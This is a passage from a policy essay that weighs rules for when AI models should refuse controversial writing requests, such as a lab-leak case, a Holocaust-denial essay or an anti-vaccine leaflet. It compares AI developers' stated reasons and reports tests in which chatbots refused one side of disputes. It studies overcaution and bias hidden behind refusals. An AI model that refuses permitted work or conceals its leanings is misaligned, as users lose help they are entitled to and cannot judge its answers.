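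OpenAI has also given other reasons for openness. When announcing the February 2025 edition, it called the free exchange of information and perspectives necessary for progress and innovation, which is close to Mill's argument. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the same edition described refusing to discuss a topic as itself a form of agenda, which is an appeal to neutrality. In March 2026, OpenAI appealed to autonomy, explaining that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone.

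Both companies also have commercial reasons to refuse some requests. The October 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to weigh such harms to Anthropic. Either company could therefore defend refusing to write an embarrassing essay even if the essay would have informed its reader.

The public does not always agree with OpenAI's judgments. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with rankings a model produced from the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

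### Six requests

Suppose that six users each ask an assistant for one of these:

- the strongest case that Covid-19 came from a laboratory
- an essay arguing that abortion should be illegal
- an essay denying the Holocaust
- a leaflet urging parents not to vaccinate their children against measles
- a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand
- the assistant's own opinion on which party should win an election

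Variety across developers gives the same answer to all six, which is that any developer may refuse as long as enough of the others do not. The other rules distinguish between them:

| Request | Viewpoint neutrality | Competing views with reasons | Human-rights test | Refusal only for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory origin | Both sides or neither | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| Abortion essay | Both sides or neither | Write it | Write it | Write it |
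| Holocaust denial | Both sides or neither | Explain the claims and why they fail | Disputed | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Vaccination leaflet | Both sides or neither | Include only well-supported claims | Require accuracy before refusing | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Flyer against the king | Same as for other leaders | Write it | Write it, with a warning | Write it, with a warning |
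| Own political opinion | Decline | Give several views | No answer | May give it |

The argument from knowledge gives the clearest support for writing the laboratory-origin essay. The question has a correct answer, experts disagree about it, and readers of a well-made case may realise that something they already know is important. Neutrality alone would let a developer refuse to argue either side, so it must be combined with a rule that favours answering.

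The rules treat the abortion essay the same way, but for a different reason. The theorems about majorities may not apply to it, though Mill's claim that people understand their own view better after hearing it challenged still does. Fairness is a more important reason, since citizens on both sides have an equal claim to help stating their case. Someone could accept that reason without caring whether the essay improved anybody's beliefs.

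A protest flyer usually contains a grievance, a slogan and a place to meet, so its readers will learn little from it. The best reason to write it is democratic: people should be able to criticise those who rule them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, said in 2011 that even heads of state can legitimately be criticised. The main reason to hesitate is the risk to the user, because Thailand imprisons people for insulting the monarchy. A warning addresses that risk and is less restrictive than a refusal, and a user in Australia may not need one. OpenAI's promise about civic participation also seems to favour writing the flyer.

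### Vaccination and the Holocaust

Viewpoint neutrality is awkward for the vaccination leaflet. Clinics have good reason to ask for leaflets that encourage vaccination, but a neutral assistant that writes those must also write leaflets that discourage it. Zhang's rule would instead judge each claim in the leaflet separately. An assistant could state that the measles vaccine sometimes causes a fever and, rarely, a seizure, because the evidence supports this, but not that the vaccine causes autism.

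Accurate claims can still mislead. A leaflet that lists every known side effect of the measles vaccine but omits that measles is far more dangerous could persuade parents to leave their children unprotected. Under the human-rights test, protecting public health is a legitimate aim, but a developer should try less restrictive measures before refusing, such as having the assistant include the risks of measles. If the user rejected that, the developer would have a better case for refusing.

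That case would rest on children's health. A leaflet claiming that astronauts never landed on the moon is at least as misleading as the vaccine leaflet, yet few people would want an assistant to refuse it as firmly. Infants too young to be vaccinated can catch measles from other people's children, and they had no chance to weigh the vaccine leaflet's arguments. Anyone who follows Scanlon in discounting harm caused through persuasion will still hesitate, but his principle concerns people's freedom to make up their own minds, which infants cannot exercise.

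Neutrality gives an even worse result for the essay denying the Holocaust. Any assistant should be able to write about how the Nazis murdered six million Jews, so strict neutrality would require it to write the denial too. Supporters of neutrality can limit the rule to reasonable disputes, but then somebody has to decide which disputes are reasonable, and the rule loses the advantage of not requiring that judgment.

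Holocaust denial is one of the few subjects on which a developer could meet Joshi's burden for refusing to argue for a falsehood. The Nazis' own records, the testimony of survivors and perpetrators, and the sites all show that the Holocaust happened, so no discovery could plausibly make denial credible. But certainty alone is not a reason to refuse. A history teacher may want to show pupils how deniers argue, and the pupils will understand the evidence better if they have to use it against those arguments.

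An assistant can meet most such needs by explaining what Holocaust deniers claim and where each claim goes wrong. It could hardly write a persuasive denial without inventing or distorting evidence, so a rule requiring accuracy would already exclude the most harmful form of the essay. Most people who want it to refuse anyway are probably thinking of the insult to survivors and the danger antisemitic propaganda poses to Jews, which are good reasons but not epistemic ones.

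Human rights lawyers have not reached a stable answer either. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews. In 2011 the Committee wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A developer whose model declines to write an essay punishes nobody, so the developer could consistently oppose such laws and still have the model refuse.

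### The assistant's own opinion

A rule of refusing only to prevent harm gives an assistant no reason to withhold its political opinions, unless influencing an election counts as a harm. The human-rights test is hardly relevant, because an assistant that keeps its views to itself does not restrict anyone else's. A neutrality rule supports declining to say which party should win, since any opinion on that would favour one party. Under Zhang's rule, the assistant would present several opinions, with the reasons for each, instead of a single one.

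A developer has a better epistemic reason to decline this request than any other, because voters who adopted the same assistant's opinion would share its mistakes. The question may also be partly about values, on which the assistant has no special competence.

Declining to give a political opinion has one epistemic drawback, which is that it can hide a model's bias. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and can allow for them. But if a model selects facts in a way that favours one party, a user who asks for its opinion and gets a polite refusal may conclude that it has no leaning. An assistant can avoid this by describing what tests have found about its political bias, which would help users judge how far to trust its summaries without telling them how to vote.

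### Who decides what is justified

Zhang's rule requires someone to judge when a justification is sufficient, which looks much like the judgment that Mill did not trust censors to make. In February 2021, a developer applying the rule to the claim that Covid-19 was man-made would probably have consulted the same health bodies as Facebook and concluded that the claim lacked sufficient justification. Its refusals could have discouraged people from looking for evidence for the claim.

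A developer can avoid much of this problem by having its assistant describe the justification for a view instead of refusing to present views it judges unjustified. The assistant would write the case for a laboratory origin and say which parts rest on documents, which on inference and which on rumour. If that description were wrong, a reader who knew better could still see the view and its evidence and object, whereas a mistaken refusal would keep the view from users.

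The standard is more useful for deciding what an assistant should mention unprompted. Someone who asks what caused the pandemic cannot read about every theory on the internet, so the assistant has to select, as an editor does. It can reasonably choose the theories that have serious evidence behind them. Wrongly omitting a theory also does less damage than refusing to discuss it, because a user who has heard of the theory can still ask about it.

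### False balance

Presenting competing views can mislead. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence favour one answer, an eleventh favours the other, and each piece doubles the odds of the answer it supports. A reader who started undecided and saw all eleven should be 99.8% confident in the first answer, because its odds double ten times and halve once. If an assistant presents one piece from each side to be fair, the reader will stay at 50%.

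A one-sided essay does not mislead in this way if the reader knows it is one-sided. Someone who asked for the best case for a laboratory origin has no reason to think it covers all the evidence. False balance is therefore mainly a problem for answers that claim to represent the whole debate, and a developer does not have to refuse one-sided essays to prevent it.

A natural remedy for those answers is to give each view space in proportion to its support, but support can be measured in several ways. A distributional model that matched public opinion would give a popular myth a lot of space. One that matched its training data would favour whoever publishes most, which on some subjects is the Chinese government. OpenAI's reference to reliable sources and Anthropic's to clear evidence are better guides, but the developer or its model must still judge which sources are reliable and which evidence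 is clear. Every rule for summarising a dispute requires such judgments, but a developer can at least have the assistant explain them, for example by saying that it gave a theory little space because few specialists accept it.

### Whether rivals would make up the difference

Variety across developers seems to avoid both problems, because no one has to define balance or sufficient justification for everyone. It works only if the assistants really differ and people use several of them.

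Suppose five assistants give estimates with independent errors, and each user adopts the estimate of the assistant they use. If the assistants have equal shares of users, the average public belief reflects five independent sources. If one assistant has 60% of users and the others have 10% each, the effective number of sources is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 2.5. If the errors also have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, the effective number falls to about 1.4. Equal shares would raise it only to about 1.5, so breaking up the largest company would help little unless the models also made different mistakes.

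Assistants with opposite politics might still make the same factual errors, because a little extra training can create their political differences, while most of their knowledge comes from similar data. For example, two models could argue for different parties but give the same wrong unemployment figure.

Having a variety of assistants does more to keep arguments available than to make answers accurate. If one assistant will make a good case for an unpopular position, users can get that case even if four others refuse. But in 2024 most of the chatbots that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested refused the same side of several disputes, and a user had no way of knowing which one would help. A developer that defends its refusals by saying users can go to a competitor should therefore check that at least one competitor accepts the request, and tell the user which.
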